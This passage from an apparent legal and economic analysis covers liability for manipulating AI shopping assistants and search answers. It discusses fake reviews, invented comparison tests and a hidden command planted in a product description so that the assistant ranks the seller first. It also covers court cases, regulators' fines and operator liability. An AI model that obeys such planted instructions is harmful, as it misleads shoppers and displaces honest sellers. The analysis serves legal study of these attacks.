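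Only an operator could run such an audit on a live system, because each request takes 512 or 1,024 versions of the ranking. The audit could help show that the shop's own design let fake reviews decide the outcome, for example through a route that relies on popularity. It doesn't identify planted pages, and Li and colleagues leave blame and legal liability to whoever reviews the result.

Rerunning the ranker without certain pages can prove that those pages had an effect but not that they were deceptive, because removing a competitor's honest website would change the ranking too. For a fair comparison, the rerun should represent a market in which the competitor advertised lawfully, so it should keep the competitor's accurate pages. It should also exclude any reviews the manufacturer bought, because they would exaggerate how often the manufacturer would have come first.

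### What the displaced rival lost

Suppose the shop runs a representative set of purifier questions 200 times with the planted pages and 200 times without them. The assistant names the manufacturer first in 20 answers with the pages (10%) and in 60 without them (30%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200), or about 3.9 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28 points. With ten runs of each kind, the same percentages would give an interval from −14 to 54 points, which is compatible with no loss.

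Shoppers ask the assistant 100,000 such questions a month, 5% of them buy the product it names first, and the manufacturer earns a margin of €20 on each sale. The manufacturer therefore loses 20,000 first places a month, and with them 1,000 sales and about €20,000 in margin. With the unrounded interval, the monthly loss is between about €12,400 and €27,600.

That range reflects only chance in the reruns. If 3% rather than 5% of shoppers buy the first-named product, the central estimate drops to €12,000, below the bottom of the range, so the shop's sales records matter as much as the reruns. The calculation also treats a sale as lost whenever the manufacturer loses first place, although some shoppers will still choose its purifier from further down the list. The 200 runs have to cover many wordings of the question, because running one wording 200 times would reveal little about the others.

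Courts have valued lost rankings before, in competition cases against Google. Traffic to rival price-comparison sites fell sharply after Google began giving its own service more prominent placement in 2008, according to Euronext. When the German site Idealo sued in Berlin, the judge said that diverted traffic suggested damage. The amount was harder to settle, and both sides filed extensive expert reports on it, according to heise's *Idealo proceedings*.

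The awards were well below the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Google Ordered to Pay €573 Million in German Shopping Suits* (2025) reports that Idealo first sought €3.3 billion and won €374 million plus €91 million in interest. Producto, another comparison service, sought €290 million and won €89.7 million plus €17.7 million in interest. Digital Journal's *Swedish court orders Google pay nearly $2 bn for favouring its price* (2026) reports that a Stockholm court found in 2026 that Google had damaged the Swedish site PriceRunner by unlawfully favouring its own service for many years. Google is appealing against the award of 14.3 billion kronor, according to Colliander's *Google överklagar miljardskadestånd till svenskt bolag* (2026). It did not appeal in a smaller case and is paying the comparison site Heureka about €17 million, according to Dobler's *Google zahlt Preisvergleich Heureka Schadensersatz*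 (2026).

These cases are only partly encouraging for displaced rivals. Google had arranged the ranking itself, and the European Commission had fined it for doing so in 2017, whereas the purifier manufacturer still has to prove that someone broke the law. Jeromin notes in *Google Shopping v. Idealo* that European civil courts have seldom dealt with damages for abuse of dominance in digital markets, so the methods for measuring them are not settled. The defendant will probably also argue that the manufacturer's sales fell for other reasons. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Euronext, described the claimants as "looking for a payout instead of investing in their own products".

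EU rules on competition damages let national judges estimate the harm when it is practically impossible or excessively difficult to calculate precisely, and German judges have similar freedom in civil damages claims generally. An estimate still needs a factual basis, which the reruns and sales records would provide.

### The buyers' loss and the harm to society

With the planted pages, the assistant names the manipulated purifier first in 40% of its answers. If it never did so in the reruns without them, the manipulation causes the assistant to name the product first to 40,000 shoppers a month, and 2,000 of them buy it. If each gets a machine worth €30 less to them than the one they would otherwise have bought at the same price, they lose €60,000 in total. The €30 also needs evidence, such as independent tests of how well each machine cleans the air.

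Adding the manufacturer's €20,000 gives €80,000, but this total understates the possible claims because it omits other makers' losses. The manipulated purifier gained 40 points and the manufacturer lost only 20, so other makers lost the remaining 20, worth another €20,000 at the same margin. The total also probably overstates the harm to society, because the sellers' losses are largely a transfer to the manipulating seller, who made the 2,000 sales instead.

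If that seller also earns €20 on each machine, its €40,000 gain offsets what the manufacturer and the other makers lost. The net harm to society is then the buyers' €60,000, plus whatever the seller spent on the deception. If the machine is cheap to make and the seller earns €45 on each, it gains €90,000, which includes part of the buyers' loss. The net harm is then €60,000 + €40,000 − €90,000 = €10,000, plus the cost of the deception.

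The manufacturer can claim its whole loss, because someone else's gain does nothing to reduce it. The net loss matters to a regulator choosing which cases to pursue and to a court weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. But it leaves out the effects on honest makers, who have less reason to improve their products if they keep losing sales to invented tests, and on shoppers, who trust the assistant less once they learn of the deception.

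### Is lost attention a harm in itself?

Of the 40,000 shoppers who saw the purifier first because of the manipulation, 38,000 did not buy it. Their attention was misdirected, but no reported judgment appears to have awarded damages for that alone.

The law mostly treats attention as a way for a business to make money. No seller owns a place in a ranking, and the Berlin judge treated diverted traffic as a sign of damage, but the amount still had to be proved. A rival that only wants the practice stopped often doesn't have to quantify its loss. A rejected job applicant may have a claim for a lost chance of work, which courts assess differently.

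The closest comparison for shoppers is loss of control over personal data, which is also intangible and affects many people slightly. Courts disagree about when it can be compensated. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim for a uniform sum for millions of iPhone users without proof of what each had suffered. But in November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can itself be damage. The case concerned data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, and the court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) requires every member of a class to have suffered concrete harm before a federal court can award damages.

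A shopper who saw a bad recommendation and ignored it would probably get nothing in any of these courts. The German ruling is the most generous, but it rests on the EU's data protection regulation, which expressly provides compensation for non-material damage, and a shopper whose attention went to the wrong purifier has not lost control of any data.

Economic theory gives attention more weight. In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato argue that as platforms grow, their control over what users see lets them extract rents from users, suppliers and advertisers. A rent is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what a competitive market would pay. Their companion paper, *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, argues that shoppers who rely on a platform's ranking may keep clicking inferior advertised products, which lets Amazon make visibility depend on payment.

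Both papers are about what a platform takes for itself. In the purifier case, the manipulating seller and its agency capture the rent by deception, and the shop may lose by it. The theory is still useful because it puts a price on a place in the ranking. A first place is worth €1 to the manufacturer (5% of €20), so it might spend up to €20,000 a month on advertisements in the shop to win back the 20,000 places it lost. The shop would then profit from a manipulation it did not cause, and the manufacturer would have an invoice for its spending, which is easier to prove than lost attention. O'Reilly and colleagues also want regulators to make platforms disclose the measures they use to allocate attention, which would give claimants some of the figures they now have to request from the operator.

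### Small losses spread over many people

A buyer who loses €30 will not hire a lawyer, but together the 24,000 buyers in the example lose €720,000 over a year. The seller keeps its profit unless someone can act for all of them.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of consumers under the Representative Actions Directive when a business breaks certain EU laws, including the ban on unfair commercial practices. They can get an order stopping the practice without proving that any individual lost money, but they have to address loss to get compensation. The Directive protects consumers, so a displaced manufacturer can't normally join, though Germany's version also covers very small businesses.

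Other countries have different rules for collective claims. US class actions for damages require that the questions common to the class outweigh the individual ones. Australia allows seven or more people with related complaints to bring a group claim. In China, consumer associations and prosecutors can bring public-interest suits. The UK has a procedure that includes everyone affected unless they opt out, but only for breaches of competition law, and planting a review is not normally such a breach.

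Group claims are harder to resolve when nobody can tell which members the manipulation affected. In the example, the manipulated purifier never came first without the planted pages, so the shop can use its order records to find the 2,000 buyers who followed the recommendation. Suppose instead that it would have come first in 10% of answers anyway. Then 500 of the 2,000 would have bought it without any manipulation, and nobody could identify those 500 from the reruns or the shop's logs. The total loss could still be calculated, at €45,000. A court would have to decide whether to award every buyer €22.50, compensate all of them in full, or dismiss the claim because no individual can prove a loss.

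Under German unfair-competition law, consumer associations and certain other bodies can demand the profit that a company made at the expense of many buyers by deliberately breaking the rules. They have to prove the company's gain but not each buyer's loss. The money goes to the federal treasury rather than to the buyers.

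## Claims against the manipulator and the agency it hired

The seller in the air-purifier example and the agency it hired are the obvious defendants. Existing law covers their invented comparison tests and bought reviews fairly well, but the hidden instruction in the product description is harder for it to cover because no shopper reads it.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | What they can win |
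|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | Regulators, and in the EU also buyers and associations | A practice likely to mislead buyers, or one on a list of banned practices | Orders to stop, fines, refunds |
| Unfair competition law | Rivals, and in some countries associations | Deception and, for money, a loss or the manipulator's profit | Orders to stop, damages or profits |
| Platform terms | The shop or search engine | A breach of its rules | Removal, demotion, closed accounts, sometimes damages |
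| Fraud | Prosecutors and deceived buyers, rarely rivals | A deliberate lie told for gain | Criminal penalties, the buyers' money back |

### Consumer protection law

Annex I of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists business practices toward consumers that are unfair in all circumstances. Since May 2022, point 23c has banned submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product, or commissioning others to do so. To stop the purifier reviews, a claimant has to prove only that they were false and that the seller or agency ordered or posted them. Their effect on the ranking matters only if the claimant seeks compensation.

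The invented comparison tests may fall under point 11, which bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the content makes the payment clear. That ban applies even if the article is accurate, so it could cover a campaign like the Qingdao boiler maker's. If point 11 does not apply, the claimant has to rely on the directive's general ban on misleading actions and show that the tests were likely to deceive average consumers and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Buyers can claim compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. When authorities in several EU countries act together against a widespread practice, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

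The UK has a similar ban, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine violators up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. The ban also covers anyone who offers to arrange fake reviews for businesses, so the authority can pursue the agency directly.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choice. It does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. Its first case over fake paid reviews on an independent shopping site, settled in 2019, was against Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. According to the FTC, the company's owner told a review broker that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell and asked the broker to make it "stay a five star". The settlement required the company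 to tell Amazon which reviews it had bought.

In 2023 the FTC took action against Bountiful, a vitamin maker that had asked Amazon to list new supplements as variations of established ones, as if they differed only in something like size or flavour. The new products then shared the established ones' ratings, reviews and "Best Seller" badges. The FTC quoted one internal message describing the aim as "to gain visibility" and another reporting that sales "spiked the second we variated the pages". Few claimants will find such direct evidence that the manipulation worked. Bountiful paid $600,000, and the FTC later sent more than $527,000 to Bountiful's customers, but the makers of competing supplements got nothing from the settlement.

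The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, in force since October 2024, bans both selling and buying fake reviews. Its main benefit is that it helps the FTC seek money from violators. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual court route to recover consumers' money, and the FTC said the new rule would strengthen its enforcement, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation as of August 2026, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). If a court counted each of 500 bought reviews as a violation, the maximum would be about $26.5 million.

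Actual penalties will probably be much lower. BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule on Reviews and Testimonials Means for Enforcement* explains that courts must consider the company's ability to pay, and that the FTC must prove a degree of knowledge, which can be difficult with small businesses. Courts have treated ignored customer complaints as evidence of knowledge, so a rival that writes to the seller about suspicious reviews may help the FTC later, even if the seller never replies.

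The FTC began enforcing the rule with warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). The rule also bars a company from passing off a website it controls as an independent source of reviews or rankings. This ban would cover a purifier seller that runs its own "independent" test site. It fits less well when an agency posts invented tests on other people's websites. The FTC might then have to rely on its general power to act against deception, which carries no civil penalty for a first violation.

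### Suits by displaced rivals

A rival cannot sue under the FTC Act or the review rule, but it can sue under the Lanham Act, the US federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The closest precedent is *Vitamins Online, Inc. v. Heartwise, Inc.* (2023), a decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about two supplement sellers on Amazon. Vitamins Online's green coffee and garcinia cambogia products were each the top seller in their category until HeartWise, trading as NatureWise, entered the market and took both top spots. NatureWise had made false claims about its ingredients, given customers free products in return for reviews, and told employees to vote favourable reviews "helpful" and unfavourable ones "unhelpful", which pushed the bad reviews onto later pages.

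A Lanham Act claimant must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, and that the statement tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience and was likely to influence purchases. The claimant must also prove that the statement entered interstate commerce and caused the claimant to lose sales or goodwill, or is likely to do so.

NatureWise argued that its votes were not false, because nobody had shown that the favoured reviews were unhelpful. Vitamins Online replied that the votes gave a false impression of unbiased customers, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2016) recounts in *Vitamins Online, Inc. v. HeartWise, Inc*. The trial judge eventually agreed with Vitamins Online and found that the vote counts were "artificially inflated and literally false", as quoted by Tushnet (2020) in *misbehavior in Amazon reviews + false ingredient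 claims = $9.5 million award*. The same reasoning would cover bought clicks and reviews.

The trial court ordered NatureWise to hand over its 2012 and 2013 profits on the products, $9,551,232, and to pay legal fees. The Tenth Circuit upheld both orders and told the trial court to reconsider punitive damages and an order against further review manipulation. A claimant who seeks the defendant's profits avoids much of the work of measuring its own loss, because it has to prove only the defendant's sales, and the defendant has to prove its own costs. In the purifier example, the seller gains €40,000 a month, twice what the manufacturer loses.

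The case is less encouraging in other respects. The award covered the false ingredient claims as well as the reviews, so it does not show how much a court would award for review manipulation alone. The court also presumed injury for 2012 and 2013 but not for later years. US courts are most willing to presume injury when the claimant and defendant are the only significant sellers in a market, a condition that a purifier maker with dozens of competitors would not meet. The litigation took ten years to reach the appeal ruling.

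Planted articles raise a further problem because the Lanham Act covers only commercial speech, and an article reporting an invented test may look like journalism. IP Update's *Lanham Act vs. First Amendment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Tenth Circuit held in a pet-food case that courts must take a "holistic" approach to deciding what counts as commercial speech. That should help claimants who can prove that a seller paid for the article.

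German law is better for displaced rivals. A competitor can demand that the seller stop, without proving fault or loss, and can often get a preliminary injunction within weeks. Damages require intent or negligence. In Australia, anyone who loses money through misleading conduct in trade can claim damages, including a rival whose customers were misled. English law is the least helpful because it has no general claim for unfair competition. A rival can sue for malicious falsehood if the invented tests rated its purifier badly, but false praise of the seller's machine is not enough.

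### China's penalties for GEO

China revised its unfair competition law in 2025. Article 9 prohibits false or misleading publicity, as well as helping another business mislead people through fake transactions or reviews. The maximum fine is 1 million yuan, or 2 million in serious cases. Fines for GEO since the March 2026 broadcast have been far smaller.

In June 2026 the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined the GEO firm Baifu 50,000 yuan (about $7,400). According to *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (Yang, 2026), Baifu had claimed a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity and placed them through media intermediaries to raise its position in AI answers. It had also bought six honorary plaques for 2,400 yuan and displayed them in its office. Baifu accepted the penalty and said the matter concerned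 only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

The firm in the October case in Shenzhen went further. IT之家 reports that it used a "GEO analysis system" to probe which content AI models favored, then posted invented industry scores on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity too.

The legal basis affects how much a regulator has to prove. Chen and Zhu, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that a regulator can establish false publicity without proving that an AI system cited the material or that a consumer believed it. The case therefore holds even if the AI's answers vary from one run to the next, though the variation may affect the size of the fine. But a regulator that accuses an agency of interfering with an AI service has to prove how it interfered and with what effect, and a wrong answer alone is not enough.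 IT之家 says that the Beijing regulator regarded Baifu's conduct as interference with AI search. On Chen and Zhu's reasoning, the regulator did not need to find interference, because the invented figures were unlawful anyway.

Most GEO is less blatant than this. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026), who teaches law at Fudan University, proposes four tests of lawful GEO: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Ge would apply them differently to four kinds of work: improving sources, covering many specific queries, controlling a reputation and intervening in the model itself. The boiler campaign might pass on truthfulness, but it would probably fail on proportionality, and it would fail on transparency if its accounts concealed who had paid. A hidden command would most obviously fail on legitimacy. The weakness of the tests is that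 an honest agency would struggle to know in advance how many articles are disproportionate.

### When only a machine reads the text

Most of these laws prohibit misleading consumers or other businesses. The purifier seller could argue that its hidden command misleads nobody, because only a machine reads it.

The seller is best understood as deceiving the shopper through the ranker. A shopper who asks for a good purifier assumes the assistant compared the products. The seller knows this and plants the command so that the shopper will wrongly believe its purifier won the comparison. A company that bribes a magazine's product tester misleads readers in the same way, although it never speaks to them.

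The seller can object that a command is not a statement of fact and so cannot be false. The only statement the shopper reads comes from the shop's assistant, and the purifier may even be a decent one. The seller can also object that, if shoppers assume rankings reflect merit alone, anyone who rewrites a product page to rank higher misleads them too. This second objection is weaker because shoppers can expect sellers to present their goods as well as they honestly can, but have no reason to expect a seller to give orders to the shop's assistant.

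In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology v Peelaers*, a 2013 case before the EU Court of Justice, a maker of sorting machines had sued a competitor for putting the maker's product names in metatags. Metatags are keywords in a web page's code that search engines read but visitors do not see. The court held that they can be advertising, even though they are written for search engines, because they can influence what consumers do. The ruling concerned a different directive, on misleading and comparative advertising, and the metatags referred to actual products. A bare command does not refer to any product, so a court could treat it differently.

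The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also has a general clause that applies even without a false statement. It prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A hidden command fits that description well, but the claimant must show a likely effect on buyers, which the outright ban on fake reviews does not require.

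Australian judges have also found conduct misleading when consumers never saw it. The hotel company Meriton altered the email addresses of guests who seemed likely to complain before passing them to the review site TripAdvisor, so that the site could not ask those guests for reviews. The Federal Court held in 2017 that this was liable to mislead the public about the hotels, and later ordered Meriton to pay a penalty of A$3 million. Meriton had distorted the information TripAdvisor used to present the hotels, without telling the public anything false.

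A Lanham Act claim over a bare command would be harder to make. The trial judge in the supplement case called the employees' voting a "device" in commercial promotion, according to Tushnet, but shoppers could see the inflated vote counts. The FTC has broader authority because it can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

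No court appears to have ruled on a hidden instruction aimed at an AI ranker. The lack of a ruling is much less of a problem if the hidden text also contains a false fact, such as an invented test score, and the assistant repeats it, because the shopper then reads the falsehood. A claimant with evidence of both the instruction and the false fact should base the case on the false fact and use the instruction to prove intent.

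### Fraud

Fraud laws in some countries cover lies told to machines. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds without human involvement. In German law, ordinary fraud requires that a person be deceived, and a separate offence of computer fraud covers manipulating data processing in a way that directly causes financial loss. A manipulated ranking causes no financial loss until a shopper decides to buy, so a German prosecutor would probably charge the purifier seller with ordinary fraud against the shoppers.

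US prosecutors can charge wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money through material lies that uses electronic communications. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that the charge doesn't require intent to cause the victim a net financial loss, so a seller can be convicted even if its purifier was worth the price. Prosecutors still have to prove intent to defraud, which is much easier for an invented laboratory test than for an exaggeration.

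Buyers can bring civil claims if they relied on the lie and lost money, but a rival usually can't because it didn't rely on the lie. The main US exception is the federal racketeering law, RICO, which offers triple damages for a pattern of fraud. In *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity* (2008), a county allocated tax liens in rotation among tied bidders, and some bidders got more than their share by having agents pose as extra participants. The Supreme Court let the bidders who lost out sue, even though only the county had been deceived.

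An agency that creates many accounts to look like many independent voices does something similar. But two years earlier, in *Anza v. Ideal Steel Supply*, the court had rejected a RICO claim by a company that blamed its lost sales on a competitor's tax fraud, because the sales could have fallen for other reasons. A purifier maker with good reruns of the ranking would have a more direct link between the wrongdoing and its losses than Ideal had, but a less direct one than the bidders who lost liens to the cheats.

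### What platforms can do to manipulators

A shop can delete fake reviews and close the seller's account under its own terms, which is usually faster than a lawsuit. Some shops also sue. Engadget's *FTC cracks down on fake Amazon reviews in landmark case* (2019) reports that Amazon had sued numerous review websites and thousands of individual providers, and that it sued the broker from the Cure case in 2016, three years before the FTC's settlement. The displaced manufacturer can't enforce the shop's contract with the seller, but it can use a breach as evidence of intent. For example, NatureWise's managers did not want Amazon to learn of the voting because they were breaking its policies.

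A platform may have no contract with the agency or the company that supplies the agency's tools. Unfair competition law can still give the platform a claim, as a 2026 judgment by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court shows. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) describes a subscription tool, costing 40 to 168 yuan, that wrote product recommendations in the style of a particular social media platform at the press of a button. The platform sued the two companies behind the tool, which described it as neutral technology.

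The court rejected this defence because the companies had aimed the tool at one platform and induced users to publish experiences they had not had. It treated the platform's collection of authentic posts as a legally protected competitive interest. It ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan and, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled*, to stop the service. The judgment concerned fake posts rather than rankings, but its reasoning would apply to a program like the one that wrote the Apollo-9 articles.

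Google's main sanction is to demote a page or remove it from search results. The May 2026 update added attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses" to the definition of spam but introduced no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). In June, eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) still described enforcement against AI spam as opaque. Demotion also applies only within Google, so the planted page stays on the web, where other companies' chatbots can find it.

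A displaced rival can report the page, but Google says it uses such reports to improve its spam detection and does not promise to act on each one. A court order may achieve more, because Google counts court-ordered removals against a site when ranking its other pages. A rival that gathers evidence by scraping search results on a large scale without Google's permission would break Google's policy against automated queries to check rankings. Google's paid developer interfaces are a safer way to collect this evidence.

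Site owners who did nothing wrong can also lose ranking, because hackers sometimes insert spam pages into a site without the owner's knowledge, and a competitor could do the same to get a rival demoted. If a human reviewer at Google imposed the penalty, the owner gets a notice and can clean up the site and ask for reconsideration. If an automated system lowered the site's ranking, there is no decision to appeal, and the owner can only fix the problem and wait.

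In the European Economic Area, Google promises faster answers and more detailed reasons in disputes over third-party content on established sites, and site owners can also use alternative dispute resolution. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under its policy on such content. US courts have offered demoted sites little help since *Search King v. Google* (2003), which treated rankings as protected opinion. If a competitor planted the spam, the site owner has a better claim against the competitor than against Google.

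### Dividing responsibility between seller and agency

Neither the seller nor the agency gets much protection from blaming the other. The seller will often say that it left the methods to the agency, and the agency that it followed the seller's brief. But the EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone who acts on a trader's behalf, so the ban on fake reviews applies directly to the agency. In Germany, a rival can get an order against the seller for what its agency did, even if the seller knew nothing, but the seller owes damages only if it was at fault. Under the FTC's rule, a company that buys fake reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake. New York's attorney general has reached settlements with "reputation management" agencies that used fake reviews for clients, according to Ad Law Access' *FTC Announces Settlement Involving Fake Amazon Reviews* (2019).

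Chen and Zhu propose a similar division for China. They would hold a client mainly responsible for the campaign if it orders fabrications or knowingly tolerates them. An agency would be separately responsible if it invents the data itself or knowingly helps a client that asks for false data. Chinese regulators have already punished a company for knowingly helping deceptive clients in another field. National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) translates the case of a Shanghai company that supplied automated calling software to loan brokers, knowing they were posing as banks. Regulators fined the company 200,000 yuan, four times what each GEO firm had to pay.

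The claim against the purifier seller therefore depends largely on what it knew, which the contract may show. A seller that pays for a guaranteed place in the top three will struggle to claim that it expected only honest work, since no agency controls the output of someone else's ranker. Without such evidence, the seller may be innocent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that an Amazon seller was not responsible for misleading customer reviews that it had neither commissioned nor adopted as its own.

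### Why manipulators often escape

A claimant first has to find out who is behind the anonymous accounts, and agencies can change what they call their services. After the March broadcast, 北京青年报 found Chinese firms that had stopped advertising influence over AI answers and sold "source management" instead. Even a known defendant may destroy evidence. NatureWise's founder deleted emails although he knew he had to keep them, and damaging documents were found only through subpoenas to third parties.

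Claims against a manipulator or agency based abroad cost more and take longer. A claimant can enforce a German judgment against an agency in another EU country without new proceedings. If the agency is in China or the United States, the claimant has to persuade a local court to recognise the judgment, and may have to sue there from the start.

The manipulator may also be unable to pay. The court order against Cure Encapsulations was for $12.8 million, but because of the defendants' finances, the FTC agreed to suspend it once they had paid $50,000 and their overdue taxes. NatureWise filed for bankruptcy protection after losing at trial, and Vitamins Online could not file its own appeal until December 2021.

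Fines may be too small to deter those who can pay. Caixin Global reports that GEO services for listed companies cost about 50,000 yuan a quarter, so the fines in Beijing and Shenzhen were roughly what an agency charges one such client for three months. A fine of that size would be less than the purifier seller's weekly profit from the manipulation. Zhao Binghao, a law professor cited by Caixin Global, wants higher penalties and clearer rules on who shares liability.

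It is easier to collect money from marketplace sellers than from anonymous agencies, because the marketplace often holds sellers' revenue before paying it out. US federal courts regularly freeze such balances in cases against foreign sellers of counterfeits. A rival seeking a manipulator's profits could ask for the same kind of freeze, but it would have to act before the manipulator withdrew the money.

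## Is the ranking the operator's own statement?

A displaced rival that can't find the manipulator, or can't collect from it, will turn to the operator. The operator will reply that the words came from someone else. If a court treats the AI answer as the operator's own statement, the operator is responsible for it much as a newspaper is for its articles. If the court accepts the operator's reply, an intermediary exemption usually protects the operator from liability for content that others supply. In the EU this protection normally lasts until the service learns that the content is illegal, while in the United States it can continue even after that.

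Suppose the purifier manufacturer, which loses €20,000 a month, discovers the planted articles and complains to the shop after five months. If the exemption applies, the manufacturer can't recover the €100,000 it lost before complaining from the shop. If the answer was the shop's own statement, the manufacturer can try to recover that money, though German courts award damages only for intent or negligence.

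### What the EU exemptions cover

Articles 4 to 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contain three exemptions from liability. Article 4 is for services that only transmit data, such as internet providers, as long as they don't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Article 5 is for temporary copies that a service keeps to pass data on more efficiently, again without changing them. Article 6 is for hosting, which means storing information that a user supplied. A host is exempt while it doesn't know of the illegal content, and stays exempt if it acts quickly once it does. If the claim is for damages, the host can lose the exemption sooner, when it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

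The DSA applies to search engines but doesn't specify which of these articles covers them. AI answers fit none of them well. A model that turns twenty web pages into three paragraphs has changed the information, which rules out Articles 4 and 5, and Article 6 covers only information that somebody else supplied. Under the DSA's preamble, the exemptions don't extend to information that comes from the service itself.

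In the purifier example, a fake review on the product page is hosted content, so the shop is exempt from liability for displaying it until it learns the review is fake. If the shop's assistant writes that customers praise the quiet motor, that sentence is new text, and the review's exemption doesn't automatically cover it.

A host does not normally lose its liability exemption by ranking other people's content. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that YouTube did not know of particular illegal uploads merely because it automatically indexed videos, let users search them and recommended some. The exemptions do not prevent a court from ordering a service to stop an infringement. The DSA's duties on the largest services to assess risks are separate from the exemptions and apply whether or not anyone can sue.

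### The German rule for ordinary search results

Germany's rule for lists of links comes from BGH (2018), a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. The claimants, who worked in IT services and sales, wanted Google to stop listing pages that insulted them, to filter out such pages in future and to pay them compensation. The court rejected every claim. It held that the pages were not Google's own content, because other people had put them online and Google had only indexed them automatically. Content posted by others becomes the search engine's own if a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for it, and courts should be slow to reach that conclusion.

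Google therefore had to act only after a specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance. A search engine operator usually has no relationship with the people who write the pages it lists, so it can't easily find out whether an accusation is true. A stricter duty would also tempt it to drop any page that someone complained about. The BGH's examples of obvious violations included clear cases of mistaken identity and pages whose author a court has already ruled against in a final judgment. A displaced rival therefore has a practical but slow option, which is to win against the agency first and then send the judgment to the search engine operator.

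The same court had taken a middle position on autocomplete five years earlier. It regarded Google's suggested search terms as Google's own content because Google's program had formed the word combinations. But according to BGH (2013), the operator is in principle responsible only once it knows of the violation, and must then prevent similar ones. Content can therefore be an operator's own without making the operator responsible before it knows of a violation, which is important for manipulated answers.

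### The Munich judgment

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to a search for a Munich publishing house. That search produced an AI Overview, the summary that appears above the search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with other companies, accused it of luring customers into subscription traps and advised readers how to respond. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and didn't mention the publisher.

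The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. On 24 February Google asked for more information. A later version of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court, still granted most of the interim injunction the companies wanted, because the old claims might reappear and Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent that.

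The court classified Google as a direct infringer, whose own conduct causes the violation, rather than an indirect infringer, who contributes to someone else's. Starting with the form of the text, it reasoned that the overview summarised the search results in its own words and under its own headings. The overview opened with "Yes", listed features of the alleged scam and ended with advice, an arrangement not found in the linked pages.

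LG München I next relied on control. It attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. This reason would fit the shop in the purifier example less well. The shop controls the catalogue, the search and the instructions to its assistant, but the model belongs to a separate provider, whose liability is a separate question.

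The court gave the most weight to the claims that appeared in none of the sources. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies or accused it of frequently changing its name. Google had therefore done more than present what others had written.

That also explains why the court did not follow the 2018 ruling. A search engine can't verify the contents of every page it lists, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages it was based on, without contacting their authors. The BGH had also worried that strict duties would endanger search engines, which people need to find their way around the internet. The Munich judges gave this worry little weight here because people can already use the links for that, and AI Overviews are an extra.

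Their last main reason was a gap in protection. The law firm had never accused the publisher of anything, so the publisher couldn't sue the firm. If Google only had to correct obvious errors, nobody would be responsible for an error that took some checking to detect.

Google argued that users see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could disprove it. German press law already takes this view of headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The court also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

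On this reasoning, Google could not rely on Article 6 of the DSA, because it had done more than host content. But the judgment is weaker authority on damages, because the publisher had asked only for an order to stop. Article 6 doesn't prevent such orders even where it applies, and German law doesn't require fault for them.

The judgment is slightly narrower than Vetrugno's conclusion in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. The court did not have to decide whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's form. It did refuse to limit the duty further to obvious violations.

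### The Berlin judgment

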